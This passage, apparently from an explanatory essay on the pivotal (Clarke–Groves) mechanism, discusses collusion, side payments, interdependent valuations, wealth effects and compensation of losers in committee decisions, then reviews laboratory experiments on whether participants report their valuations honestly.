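2. **The decision depends only on how many members gain from adoption at those payments.** Suppose two sets of valuations have the same number of gainers but lead to different decisions. Then in one of the two cases, either the gainers or the losers could get the decision they prefer by misreporting how strongly they feel.

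The committee must therefore adopt the proposal when the number of gainers reaches some threshold. The result does not cover cases in which a member is exactly indifferent. Conversely, under a mild restriction on beliefs, every such voting rule is safe from coalitions of this kind. Unlike Drexl and Kleiner's case for voting, this argument needs no assumptions about how valuations are distributed. But it requires complete protection against coalitions, and a committee might reasonably accept some risk of collusion in return for better decisions.

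Some collusion helps the committee as a whole. In Tideman and Tullock's three-voter example, voters 1 and 3 could avoid their combined payment of $50 by reporting $60 each. The same proposal would pass, and the three voters together would be $10 better off than under the status quo, instead of $40 worse off.

### Side payments

If members can pay one another, even people on opposite sides can collude. On the lane committee, Ana pays £450 to overrule Ben and Cleo. If she instead pays Ben £225 to report a gain of £250 rather than a loss of £200, the reports other than hers sum to zero, and she pays the committee nothing. Ben's lie costs him nothing, because the lane would have been paved anyway. Ana and Ben each end up £225 better off, and Cleo is no worse off. Only the outsider who would have received the £450 loses. Cleo could offer Ana the same deal by reporting a gain of £200, so competition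 between the neighbours might push the price very low.

Voting rules are also vulnerable to side payments. Under majority rule, Ana could pay Ben £250 to vote for the paving, which would produce the efficient decision. But she would still gain from paying the same bribe if Cleo stood to lose £700, and the paving would then be inefficient.

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) considers bribes in which one member pays another to misreport and nobody else is involved. If valuations can be any sums of money, a rule never allows a profitable bribe only if its decision and payments are the same whatever anybody reports. This applies whether or not the rule is meant to be efficient. For choices about the amount of a public good, *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) proves a similar impossibility for a wide class of rules, again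 by letting two people maximise their combined wellbeing.

Schummer assumes that the two members trust each other completely, and his result applies most directly when they know each other's valuations. Otherwise, one can cheat the other. If Ben values the paving at £250, for example, he might tell Ana that he was about to report a loss, so that she pays him for a report he would have made anyway. Schummer describes a 1996 result by Jacques Crémer that some Groves mechanisms are safe from pairs who don't know each other's valuations, if their agreement must leave neither able to gain by cheating the other. Groups of three can still manipulate every Groves mechanism, although two of the three can then manipulate the group's agreement.

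Fay and Gus need much less information. They can agree to report £100 each if both favour the proposal, and to report honestly otherwise. Neither has a reason to lie about which side they are on, and no money has to change hands.

### One person with two seats

If Fay controlled both supporters' seats, she could report £100 from each and get the proposal passed without paying or having to trust anyone. She would still have to judge the opposition correctly, because if she misjudged it, she could owe payments for both seats.

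By the same approximation as before, her best plan in a large, evenly divided group is to report her full valuation from every seat, without exaggerating. Each seat then adds as much to her expected gain as the first did. If she values the proposal at £100 and is in the earlier group with 100 others, each seat adds about £2.

A fixed list of members, with one report from each person, removes this opportunity. If a committee knows that one person controls several seats, it can treat those seats as a single member, as it can with a known coalition. Both measures are much easier for three households on a lane than for an online group whose members can join under several names.

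### What else can a committee do?

Allies gain less when their own stakes are small, but they can still cause other members large losses. Fay and Gus gain only £20 between them, yet Hal loses £60, and they could make him lose £6,000 just as easily if they knew how high to bid. The mechanism is therefore safest for decisions in which nobody has much to lose.

A fixed membership keeps out false identities, but it also gives people time to build trust and return favours. Asking only a random sample, as Green and Laffont proposed, would make it harder for allies to cooperate. If 100 people are drawn from 10,000, two particular allies have about a one in 10,000 chance of both being chosen. A committee of ten can't use this defence without losing much of the information it needs.

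Tideman and Tullock also suggest deciding many issues at once, since people who agree about one may disagree about another. They "suspect" that their process is less open to coalitions than most voting methods, but they offer no evidence. Deciding several issues together also gives members more to trade. Suppose Fay gains £10 from one proposal and loses £2 from another, Gus has the opposite preferences, and Hal loses £60 from each. Fay and Gus are on opposite sides of either proposal alone. But if each reports a gain of £100 from each proposal, both pass and nobody pays anything. Fay and Gus each gain £8 overall, and Hal loses £120.

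## What if members' valuations are not fixed sums of their own money?

The argument for honest reports assumes that each member knows what the proposal is worth to her, regardless of what the others know, and would pay with her own money. But committee members often disagree because they have seen different evidence. Some spend an organisation's money rather than their own, and some could never afford to pay what a decision is worth to them.

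### Evidence about a shared question

Suppose Jo and Kit are deciding whether to buy a box of old books, resell them and split the profit equally. Each privately estimates the profit per person, and the true figure is the average of the two estimates. Jo's estimate is £6 and Kit's is −£4, so the deal is worth £1 to each. Jo doesn't know Kit's estimate and expects it to be zero, so she reports £3. Kit likewise expects Jo's estimate to be zero and reports −£2. The total is £1, so they buy the books, and Jo pays £2 for something worth £1 to her.

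She would have done better to report nothing. Her payment is supposed to match the loss she causes Kit, but Kit actually gains £1. He reported a loss only because he hadn't seen her estimate.

Jo can protect herself by reporting less than her full estimate, because she pays only when Kit's estimate is negative, which is also when the books are worth less than she thought. Bidders for drilling rights face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the oil. If Kit reports half of his estimate, Jo does best to report a quarter of hers. If he reports only a quarter, her best report falls to a sixth, and it keeps falling towards zero as his does. The decision is still right if both shrink their estimates in the same proportion, but they may not. If Jo reports half of £6 and Kit a quarter of −£8, the total is £1, and they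 buy books that lose each of them £1.

When a member's valuation depends on what other members know, no report is dominant. *Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (2023) explains that if one person misreports what she knows, another may not know his own true valuation. A committee can at most hope that honesty is each member's best choice when the others are honest too.

Jo and Kit can drop the payments and just add up their estimates, because their interests are identical and neither gains by misleading the other. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) shows that suitable payments can also work when interests differ, if each member's evidence can be summarised as a single number. Members report their evidence instead of their valuations. For each member, the committee takes the others' reports as given and finds the cutoff, which is the value of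 her evidence that would make the proposal's total value zero. If the proposal is adopted, she pays the net loss it would cause the others at that cutoff. In the books example, Jo's cutoff is £4. At that figure Kit would lose nothing from the deal, so Jo pays nothing.

This works only if evidence that makes the proposal better for her also makes it better for the committee as a whole. Suppose Ana alone knows how many extra cars a day a paved lane would bring. Ben would gain £300 from the paving if it brought no extra cars, but each car costs him £20 and is worth £10 to Ana's café. The committee should pave the lane if there will be 20 cars but not if there will be 40. Ana gains £200 in the first case and £400 in the second, so if she would pay a given price for the paving with 20 cars, she would also pay it with 40.

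Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Public Projects*, prove that a condition of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for a broad class of public decisions. Where it fails, no truthful mechanism without lotteries can guarantee any fixed share of the possible welfare. Lotteries help little. Even when each piece of good news matters less the better the other news is, there are cases where no mechanism that stays truthful whatever the lottery's outcome can guarantee more than choosing a project at random. But if the group can exclude people from the project, as it can with a library or a swimming pool, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee a quarter of the possible welfare, provided each member's evidence adds to her valuation separately from everyone else's.

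### When taste and evidence are mixed

The problem is harder when a member has both evidence and tastes of her own. Suppose Jo and Kit share a house and are considering a heat pump. Jo knows how much it would save each of them, and she also likes the idea for its own sake. Kit dislikes the idea and, leaving aside any saving, would pay £900 to avoid it.

| | Saving of £200 each | Saving of £400 each |
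|---|---|---|
| Jo's liking for the pump | £400 | £200 |
| Total value to Jo | £600 | £600 |
| Total value to Kit | −£700 | −£500 |
| Value to both | −£100 | £100 |

They should install the pump only in the second case. But it is worth £600 to Jo in both, so she will make the same choice in both at any price except exactly £600, when she is indifferent. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that when taste and evidence vary separately, no payments can guarantee the efficient decision, even if honesty only has to be best on average. They assume that a member can't infer anything about another's information from her own. The result holds even if a member's evidence matters very little to the others. With only two options, the pair could treat Jo's £600 as a single piece of evidence and act on the saving that such a figure usually reflects, but they would sometimes be wrong.

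Mezzetti (2004) avoids the impossibility in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* by changing the timing. The committee decides first and settles the payments only after members find out what the decision was worth to them. If Jo exaggerates a £200 saving to get the pump installed, Kit discovers that he has lost £700, and Jo pays £700 for something worth £600 to her. If the saving really is £400, she pays £500 and gains £100.

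Jo's payment now depends on Kit's account of his loss. Kit would inflate the loss if he received the money, and if he doesn't receive it, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to take care over the figure. Both also have to wait for the bills to arrive. Members may not want to take part. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, give an example of a buyer and a seller in which a mechanism of this type is efficient and makes honesty an equilibrium, but never guarantees that both will want to trade.

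An ordinary committee would probably start by discussing the evidence. Once Jo has shown Kit the installer's figures, only their tastes are private, and the pivotal mechanism works as usual. Jo may still hide figures that don't suit her, but she has less to gain if other members have seen similar ones. The economists McLean and Postlewaite rely on a similar condition, which they call being "informationally small".

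### When members can't pay what an outcome is worth

Groves and Ledyard list bankruptcy among the mechanism's limitations. Suppose a member values a proposal at £100 but has only £20, and the other reports sum to −£60. If she reports £100, the proposal passes and she owes £60. If the committee takes her £20 and forgives the rest, she can safely report £1,000 next time, because she can't lose more than she has. The committee therefore has to refuse reports larger than a member could pay.

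Reporting £20 is then a dominant strategy for her. She still faces a single price, so she can't do better than report the most she would pay, even if each pound matters more to her as she has fewer left. Honest reporting in this sense is dominant even without quasi-linear utility, but the decision needs quasi-linear utility to be efficient. With her report of £20, the total is −£40, so the committee rejects a proposal whose benefits exceed its costs by £40.

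With three or more options, wealth effects make even an honest report hard to define. Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay $22 to have option B instead of C, and $32 to have A instead of B. He would pay $50, not $54, to have A instead of C, because spending $22 to move from C to B would leave him poorer, and he would then pay only $28 more to move from B to A. No single set of values for the three options fits all three amounts.

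The committee could ask about each pair separately, but then the totals can form a cycle. Suppose a second voter has the opposite preferences and would pay $31, $21 and $51. Then A beats B by $1, B beats C by $1, and C beats A by $1. Tideman and Tullock would rather have voters approximate their preferences on one scale.

This can't happen with a single yes-or-no question, which has only one pair of options, but it can when a committee decides several questions at once. If the member with £20 reports £20 on each of two proposals, she could owe £40. If she reports £10 on each, she may lose one that she could have won for £15 while the other passed without her help. Her best reports depend on the prices, which she doesn't know.

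### Other people's money, and later decisions

The members might be delegates who pay from their departments' budgets. Suppose a proposal would save one delegate trouble she would pay £100 of her own money to avoid, and she minds losing a pound of the budget a quarter as much as losing a pound of her own. She would let the department pay up to £400, so her dominant strategy is to report £400. If she doesn't care about the budget at all, she reports the largest figure the rules allow.

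In practice, the delegates who care least about their departments' money would inflate their reports the most and so have the most influence. Inflation would do no harm if every delegate inflated her report by the same factor and personal stakes matched those of the departments. Charging delegates personally wouldn't solve the problem, because the delegate would then report her own £100, whatever the proposal was worth to her department. Her pay has to rise and fall with the department's results, after its payments to the committee. Groves's division managers had this incentive because they kept their divisions' profits.

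Members' valuations can include a decision's effect on later decisions. If paving the lane would make the committee more likely to install street lights next year, which Cleo would hate, she can lower her valuation of paving accordingly. The incentive to report honestly fails only when the *report* itself has consequences beyond the decision and the payments, such as earning goodwill from a neighbour who hears about it.

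A little goodwill can distort reports a great deal, because small lies cost so little. Suppose valuations are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100, and each pound of exaggeration earns a member goodwill she values at a penny. The expected cost of exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration but shrinks as the group grows. She does best to exaggerate by about £25 when there are 100 other members and by about £250 when there are 10,000.

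Secret reports would prevent this. In *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, Pivato (2011) would also keep the identities of pivotal voters secret, so that nobody could reward or punish them afterwards, but doubts whether this is feasible. On a small committee, the payments reveal information about the reports. When Ana receives a bill for £450, she knows that Ben and Cleo together reported a loss of exactly that much. On a committee of two, a pivotal member learns the other member's exact report.

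### Do the rich have more say?

Suppose a proposal is worth £900 to one wealthy member and costs each of nine poorer members £80. The total is £180, so it passes, and the wealthy member pays £720. If an extra pound matters three times as much to each of the others as to her, their combined loss of £720 matters as much as a loss of £2,160 would to her. The group's total wellbeing then falls, even though the decision is efficient in money.

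If a decision improves a member's wellbeing by *u*, and a pound is worth *c* to her in the same units, her honest report is *u*/*c*. Money usually matters less to people who have more of it, so a richer member's *c* is smaller and her report is larger for the same *u*. Pivato notes that in 2007 a tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income. If reports were proportional to income, that tenth could effectively control a national vote.

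In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2014) answer the same worry about quadratic voting by arguing that the taboo on buying votes reflects the harm money does under one-person-one-vote majority rule, and that their system would make outcomes fairer than they are now. Quadratic voting also returns the money to the voters, whereas the nine people the wealthy member outbid get nothing from her £720.

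Tideman (1977) took up the moral case for the mechanism in *Ethical foundations of the demand-revealing process*, citing John Rawls, John Harsanyi, and James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who all judge rules by what people would accept before knowing how the rules would affect them. This test favours the mechanism when members are about equally rich, because a person who could turn out to be any of them would want the decisions with the highest total value, as long as the payments didn't use up the gain. But someone who might be any of the ten members above would reject that proposal, because she would be nine times as likely to be one of the poorer members as the richer one.

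A defender can reply that society should correct unfair wealth directly and leave committees to make efficient decisions. Tideman and Tullock present their results as "subject to any given distribution of wealth", and say that the process could also be applied to redistribution. The defender's reply is reasonable if society makes the correction, but otherwise poorer members keep losing decisions because they are poor.

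### Weighting reports by wealth

If a committee agrees on how much more a pound means to some members than to others, it can give those members' reports more weight. If each of the nine poorer members' reports counts three times, the wealthy member would have to pay £2,160 to get the proposal through, so she lets it fail. Honesty is still dominant as long as the committee doesn't base the weights on what members report, because her price then depends only on the weights and the others' reports. However, members have a reason to look poorer than they are.

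Pivato proposes a way for a large population to find the weights from experience. It is meant for questions that don't affect people's incomes, such as how to divide a fixed budget between parks and festivals.

1. **Set a fee for each wealth group.** The fee might be £500 for a poor group and £5,000 for a rich one.
2. **Ask voters how strongly they feel.** In a yes-or-no vote, each voter gives a number from 0 to 1, which is the highest chance of paying her fee that she would accept to get her way.
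3. **Charge pivotal voters with a lottery.** Suppose a supporter reports 0.6 and the other reports sum to −0.25. The proposal passes, and she has a 25% chance of paying her fee.
4. **Adjust the fees.** If a group's average report is higher than the whole population's, its fee goes up for the next vote. If too many people report the maximum of 1, all the fees go up.

The lottery deals with wealth effects. Losing £2,000 may hurt a person more than twice as much as losing £1,000. But if she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, a 50% chance of losing £1,000 is exactly twice as bad for her as a 25% chance. Pivato acknowledges that real people often don't weigh outcomes this way.

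In one of Pivato's examples, with ten wealth groups and the right fees, about 507,000 voters are enough to keep every group's average influence within 1% of the overall average in 99% of votes. But finding the right fees could take a long time. In another example, even if the starting fees are at least a quarter of what they should be, it may take 150 referendums to ensure that fewer than 1% of voters report the maximum in at least 96% of votes.

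The method also assumes that, on average, rich and poor people care equally about public questions. If poor people care more about parks, raising their fees takes away influence they ought to have. Pivato accepts that nobody can tell whether a particular person bids more because she is richer, less materialistic or more committed, so aims only for equality between groups. The mechanism isn't designed for decisions that affect both incomes and quality of life, such as zoning or most roads, so it would not suit the lane even if thousands of people lived there.

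Redistribution needs a different approach. Members' valuations of a proposal that only moves money between them always sum to zero, so the ordinary mechanism can't choose between such proposals. Pivato would divide households at random into ten or more groups and have a jury from outside each group set that group's personal taxes. Jurors wouldn't know which group they were judging, and all the juries would decide at the same time, so nobody could vote to set a precedent for her own taxes.

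### What happens to the losers?

Tideman and Tullock raise the objection that their process would permit confiscation. Suppose forty neighbours would each gain £6,000 if the town demolished a house and turned the site into a park, while the owner would lose £200,000. The net gain is £40,000, so the proposal passes and she gets no compensation. No neighbour is pivotal, so none of them pays. The result could be harsher if the house is all she owns, because she couldn't pay £200,000 to keep it and would have to report less.

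They reply that majority rule has the same potential for confiscation, and that people using either system would want constitutional limits on what it could decide. Such a limit might allow a proposal to take someone's property only if it included reasonable compensation. Suppose a valuer sets this at £180,000 and the neighbours share the cost equally. Each neighbour's gain falls to £1,500, and the owner's loss falls to £20,000, a tenth of what it was. The total net gain is still £40,000, so the park still goes ahead. The compensation must not depend on the owner's report, or she would have a reason to exaggerate. How well it protects her therefore depends on how accurately the valuer judges what the house is worth to her.

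Universal participation doesn't protect the owner, because the neighbours would still take her house if she abstained. She would need the stronger guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than under the status quo. That guarantee rests on the moral claim that people are entitled to keep what they already have.

If a project harms nobody apart from its cost, and somebody else covers any deficit, an efficient, strategy-proof rule can provide this stronger guarantee. In the lane example, each household could pay the amount by which the *others'* benefits fall short of the £1,200 cost, and only if the paving goes ahead.

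| Household | Benefit | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1,000 | £850 | £150 |
| Ben | £200 | £50 | £150 |
| Cleo | £150 | £0 | £150 |
| Total | £1,350 | £900 | £450 |

Everyone gains, but the payments are £300 short of the cost, because each household receives the project's whole net value of £150. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) explains that a Groves mechanism can reduce such a shortfall only by charging members for taking part. Voluntary participation limits those charges, since a member who gets no benefit from the project must not lose by joining in. On the lane, no charge is possible, because if any one household's benefit were zero, the other two households' benefits would at most cover the cost and the project would have no net value.

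Fryxell proposes a cost-sharing version of the pivotal mechanism for a large population whose government can tax, so it does not suit three households on a lane. This version is strategy-proof and efficient, and it meets a new participation condition and a new fairness principle, both of which Clarke's version violates.

Voluntary payment can work better when the group can keep out people who don't pay. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, shows that in a large economy a simple fixed fee comes close to the best voluntary arrangement, and that honesty is a dominant strategy. A town could finance a swimming pool this way without making anyone pay more than the pool was worth to them. But people who valued it at less than the fee would stay away, even if there was room for them.

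## Do people report honestly when the mechanism is tried?

In laboratory tests of the pivotal mechanism, many participants misreport their valuations, even though they could never do better than by reporting truthfully. Their groups still make the efficient decision more often than one would expect from the number of honest reports, because many false reports don't change the outcome.

### Groups that tried it

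Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the mechanism with groups of 10 to 60 people. It took some time but was otherwise not difficult to use. In about a tenth of cases, the decision differed from the one a majority vote would have produced. The efficiency gain from these reversals was 2.25% of the net benefit of making efficient decisions, while the payments came to 3.04%. If the payments went outside the group, its members would therefore have done slightly better by voting.

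Both percentages are far below the theoretical figures for an evenly divided group and closer to those for proposals of varying popularity, so most of the proposals in Tideman's groups were probably clear-cut. Many participants liked that the procedure took account of how strongly they felt, but others strongly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

Tideman's percentages do not show whether the members were honest. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, say that this study and others of its time were not well-controlled tests. In a laboratory, the experimenter can identify false reports by setting each participant's valuation. The experimenter does this by promising to pay the participant that sum if the group adopts the proposal, or to deduct it if the valuation is negative.

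The same family of payment rules is also used commercially on a large scale. Homma and colleagues note that Facebook allocates advertising space with a VCG mechanism. But advertisers bid for similar things repeatedly, so they have more chance to learn than a committee member who faces a new proposal each time.

### Fewer than one honest report in ten

In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) designed simple, direct tests in which they explained the rule to groups of five or ten people, who each knew their own valuation but not the others'. Fewer than 10% of the reports were honest, according to Homma, Wakayama and colleagues' (2017) review of earlier experiments. Attiyeh and colleagues found more misreporting than they had expected, even given research on related mechanisms, and they left the reason open. They concluded that the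 mechanism did not deserve "further practical consideration" (quoted in Saijo and Yamato, 2007, *セキュア遂行*, "Secure Implementation").

Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the pivotal mechanism induce truth-telling?*, thought that participants might not be able to see why honesty was best. Someone who works through a few cases will keep finding lies that do just as well as the truth, and she may never reach the case in which her lie would cost her money. To test this idea, they varied how much participants could learn about the payoffs:

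- **No extra information.** Participants received only an explanation of the rule. About 16% of reports were honest, and the outcomes were poor.
- **"Wide" information.** Each participant experienced a variety of valuations. The false reports moved closer to the truth.
- **"Deep" information.** Each participant also received a detailed table of payoffs. The share of honest reports rose to 47%.

A committee benefits when its members tell smaller lies, even if they lie just as often, because a lie changes the decision only when it is large enough to overcome the margin.

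### False reports and correct decisions

Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, gave the mechanism an easier test. Participants saw only a table with the payoff for every combination of their own choice and their partner's, with no explanation of the rule. Saijo and Yamato, who worked on the study, argue that a mechanism that fails under such favourable conditions will hardly work anywhere else.

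Forty people used the pivotal mechanism, half of them in Tokyo in 1998 and half at Purdue University in Indiana in 2003. In each of eight or ten rounds, a participant who would lose 6 from a project was paired with a new partner who would gain 8. Each person chose one of 25 possible reports. Adopting the project was efficient because it would produce a total gain of 2.

Because reports had to be whole numbers, each participant had two dominant strategies, the honest report and the one just below it. If we count either report as honest, both members were honest in 90 of the 180 pairs. In another 60 pairs, the project went ahead despite at least one false report. The remaining 30 pairs wrongly rejected it.

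Homma and colleagues ran a similar test with 40 students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who played 20 rounds in pairs and earned about $33 each for two hours. The project cost 20, split equally. It was worth 9 to one member of the pair and 13 to the other, so their valuations were −1 and 3. Counted the same way, 78% of the individual reports were honest.

The last column of the next table shows how often pairs would have adopted the project if they had picked their reports at random.

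| | Both members honest | Efficient decision | Efficient decision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and colleagues | 50% | 83% | 44% |
| Homma and colleagues | 61% | at least 92% | 52% |

A lie that leaves the decision unchanged can still be costly to others. If the participant whose true loss is 6 reports a loss of 8, her partner pays 8 instead of 6 and gains nothing from the project.

Two people who repeat the same decision many times also have an easier task than most committees. In a group of ten, the members' errors might cancel out or add up, so the table is a poor guide to how often such a group would decide correctly.

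### Compared with voluntary contributions

A group can also fund a project by asking each member to offer a contribution. If the offers cover the cost, the project goes ahead and everyone pays what she offered. Otherwise nobody pays. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way. Members can free-ride by offering too little, but the rule is easy to understand.

In their main experiment, Homma and colleagues explained the rules of both methods and told participants both members' benefits, again 9 and 13. Forty people used each method, taking a comprehension test and then playing 20 rounds with changing partners. At the end, one participant drew a card to decide which round the experimenters would pay for.

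The two methods did not differ significantly in how often pairs made the efficient decision. Voluntary contributions did better on whether the pair avoided waste, whether both members ended up at least as well off as before, and how much of the possible gain the pair kept.

However, the chosen benefits put the pivotal mechanism at a disadvantage. With honest reports, the member with the smaller benefit loses 1, and her partner pays 1, half of the pair's total gain, to an outsider. An honest pair would therefore have failed on the first two measures and scored 50% on the third. If the project had been worth more than 10 to both members, neither would have been pivotal, and they would have kept the whole gain by reporting honestly.

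Participants also played more consistently with voluntary contributions. Of the 40, 35 mostly offered 8 and 12, which split the gain equally, or settled on those offers by the second half of the session. With the pivotal mechanism, 27 of 40 were honest by the same standard. But when Homma and colleagues replaced the explanations with payoff tables, pairs took the efficient decision significantly more often under the pivotal mechanism than with contributions, where 79% of pairs did so.

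Participants also knew each other's benefits, which matters because a contributor has to guess what her partner will offer. In their working paper, Homma and colleagues also used payoff tables to test pairs in which each person knew only her own benefits, which is closer to the situation of committee members who don't know one another's valuations. Contributors in these pairs played their equilibrium strategies significantly less often, while honesty under the pivotal mechanism did not change significantly. The pivotal mechanism led to more efficient decisions, but contributions were better at ensuring that nobody lost. The two methods did not differ significantly in waste or in the gain that pairs kept.

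### Do dishonest equilibria lead people astray?

The pivotal mechanism's dishonest Nash equilibria may be one cause of misreporting. Saijo and colleagues cite the poor experimental results as one of their reasons for studying secure implementation, which rules out equilibria that lead to a wrong decision. If dishonest equilibria were the main problem, we would expect participants to settle into them.

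In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, 165 of the 625 possible pairs of reports were equilibria in which the pair wrongly rejected the project, and 162 were equilibria in which they adopted it. Rejecting the project and paying nothing would even have left the pair 4 better off in total than reporting honestly, because with honest reports the project brought them a total gain of 2 but cost them 6 in payments.

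Yet only one of the 180 pairs reached a bad equilibrium. In the other 29 pairs that made the wrong decision, at least one member could have done better by changing her report. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) counted 96 bad equilibria in their payoff table, but none of the 400 pairs who used it reached one. Bad equilibria therefore explain almost none of the wrong decisions in these two experiments.

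Cason and colleagues also tested a Groves mechanism that has no dishonest equilibria. Another 40 people chose an amount of a public good rather than answering yes or no. One member of each pair wanted 12 units and the other 17, and the mechanism supplied the average of their reports. Both members were honest in 146 of 180 pairs, or 81%, compared with 50% under the pivotal mechanism.

This result supports secure implementation less strongly than it appears to, because lying also lowers a participant's payoff more under the second mechanism. In that mechanism's payoff formula, before rounding and rescaling, a participant who misreports by *k* units loses *k*²/2 whatever her partner reports, so she loses 2 if she misreports by 2 units and 50 if she misreports by 10. Since participants hardly ever settled into the pivotal mechanism's bad equilibria, these larger losses are the more likely reason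 for the difference.

### Lies that cost nothing

Under the pivotal mechanism, an honest report is only weakly dominant, so a participant can lie repeatedly without losing anything. In the game that Cason and colleagues used, if the participant who would gain 8 is honest, 11 of her partner's 25 possible reports, including the honest one, give the partner the same payoff. If the partner is honest, 15 of her own 25 reports, again including the honest one, give her the same payoff.

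If this lack of feedback causes misreporting, the lies that persist should mostly be ones that cost the liar nothing. Among the 90 pairs with at least one dishonest member, 61 were in an equilibrium, so neither member could have gained by being honest. If these pairs had chosen at random among the combinations with at least one dishonest report, we would expect about 47. In the payoff-table experiment by Homma and colleagues, the corresponding figure was 128 of 158, compared with about 83 by chance. Saijo and Yamato report that about 90% of pairs were in an equilibrium in the later rounds, so participants seem to have stopped making most of the mistakes that cost them money.

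Healy (2006), in *Learning dynamics for mechanism design*, found a similar pattern in groups of five choosing an amount of a public good. Half of the decisions under the VCG mechanism were honest. Across the mechanisms Healy tested, participants behaved much as if they were choosing the best response to the average of the last few rounds. Someone who learns this way will abandon a lie that has recently cost her money but has no reason to abandon one that hasn't.

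In the main experiment by Homma and colleagues, even the lies that reduced a participant's earnings did so only slightly. A participant with the larger benefit lost one or two points if she blocked the project while her partner was honest. Each point was worth 177 yen, but the experimenters paid for only one round in 20, so her expected loss was about 9 to 18 yen. A committee member with hundreds of pounds at stake would have more reason to think carefully, but fewer chances to learn by repetition.

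A lack of feedback explains why people don't correct their lies, but it doesn't explain why they lie in the first place.

### Caring about the other person

Some participants may misreport on purpose because they care what happens to their partners. In the main experiment by Homma and colleagues, three of the 20 participants with the smaller benefit regularly overstated that benefit. If the partner was honest, overstating saved the partner from paying and cost the participant nothing.

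Three of the 20 participants with the larger benefit regularly underreported it. This could stop the project, which reduced their own payoff but saved their partner from a loss. Someone who dislikes being better off than her partner might prefer that result. Homma and colleagues calculate that a participant would underreport when paired with an honest partner if each point of advantage bothered her as much as losing more than two-thirds of a point herself. They say they did not design the experiment to distinguish between theories of this kind.

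The proof of dominance does not cover people with such motives. Explaining the mechanism more clearly wouldn't necessarily change their reports. Tacit collusion seems a less likely cause, since *The pivotal mechanism revisited* reports little of it among participants who could not communicate.

### When honesty is hard to recognise

In a project that ran from 2004 to 2006, Soyama and Mori paired each participant with a computer that chose its reports at random. The participants had between 3 and 13 possible reports, and quite a few chose as if the payment did not exist. Dishonest equilibria cannot explain this, because the computer never responded to the participants, and neither can concern for a partner, because they had no other person to help or harm. These participants had probably misunderstood the mechanism or found it too hard to work out.

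In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a way to describe this difficulty. A strategy is *obviously* dominant if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, starting from the point where the two first differ. A mechanism is **obviously strategy-proof** if honesty is obviously dominant for everyone. Kawagoe (2022), in *行動メカニズム・デザインに関する概説* ("An Overview of Behavioural Mechanism Design"), gives the example of a bidder in a second-price auction who values an object at $10. Honesty is dominant for her but not obviously dominant, because she might lose and gain nothing if she bids $10, but might win and pay only $8 if she bids $11.

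The pivotal mechanism fails the test in the same way. In Tideman and Tullock's example, voter 1 values the proposal at $30. If she reports $30, the proposal may fail and leave her with nothing. If she reports $45, it may pass without any payment from her, which leaves her $30 better off. To see that exaggerating doesn't help, she has to compare the two reports at each total the other voters' reports might produce.

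The choice is easier in an auction with a rising price. While the price is below her valuation, a bidder can't do worse by staying in than by leaving at once. In 1987, Kagel, Harstad and Levin found that bidders followed their dominant strategy much more often in this kind of auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction.

Two committee members who know they are on opposite sides could decide in a similar way. The chair would read out a rising price until one gave way, and the other would get the decision she wanted and pay that price. This gives the same result as the pivotal mechanism, but the procedure doesn't extend directly to larger committees, where the reports of members on the same side add up.

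Li's test does not fully explain when people report honestly. In the experiment by Cason and colleagues, honesty was not obviously dominant under either mechanism. Under the mechanism for choosing an amount, the participant who wanted 12 units could lose 72 by reporting honestly if her partner made an extreme report, but only 0.5 by reporting 13 if her partner reported 12. Yet pairs were honest much more often under that mechanism than under the pivotal one. People seem to report honestly more often when lying lowers their payoff, even if honesty is not obviously dominant in Li's sense.

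If people misreport because they don't see that honesty is best, telling them so should help, even though it changes neither the payoffs nor the equilibria. Masuda, Sakai and colleagues (2019) tested this in a Vickrey auction for several units, in *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*. They found that 20% of bids were honest without the advice and 47% with it, and that the advice made the auction more efficient. From similar experiments with an auction in which winners pay their own bids, they concluded that participants were not simply trying to please the experimenter.

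The payoff tables that Kawagoe and Mori handed out had a similar effect, but there is more than one possible reason. A table makes the mechanism easier to understand, and it also shows a participant what a lie would cost her in situations she has not yet experienced. Tables may help less when they replace an explanation of the rules. In the experiments by Homma and colleagues, 25 of 40 participants who had only a table were consistently honest, compared with 27 of 40 who had heard the rules.

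Kawagoe concludes that attempts to design mechanisms for people who miss their dominant strategy have not yet succeeded, and that participants won't recognise honesty as their best choice without advice or extra information. A committee can easily provide both by telling members that an honest report is best for them and working through some examples. But many members may still misreport, since more than half of the bids in the auction with advice were misreports.
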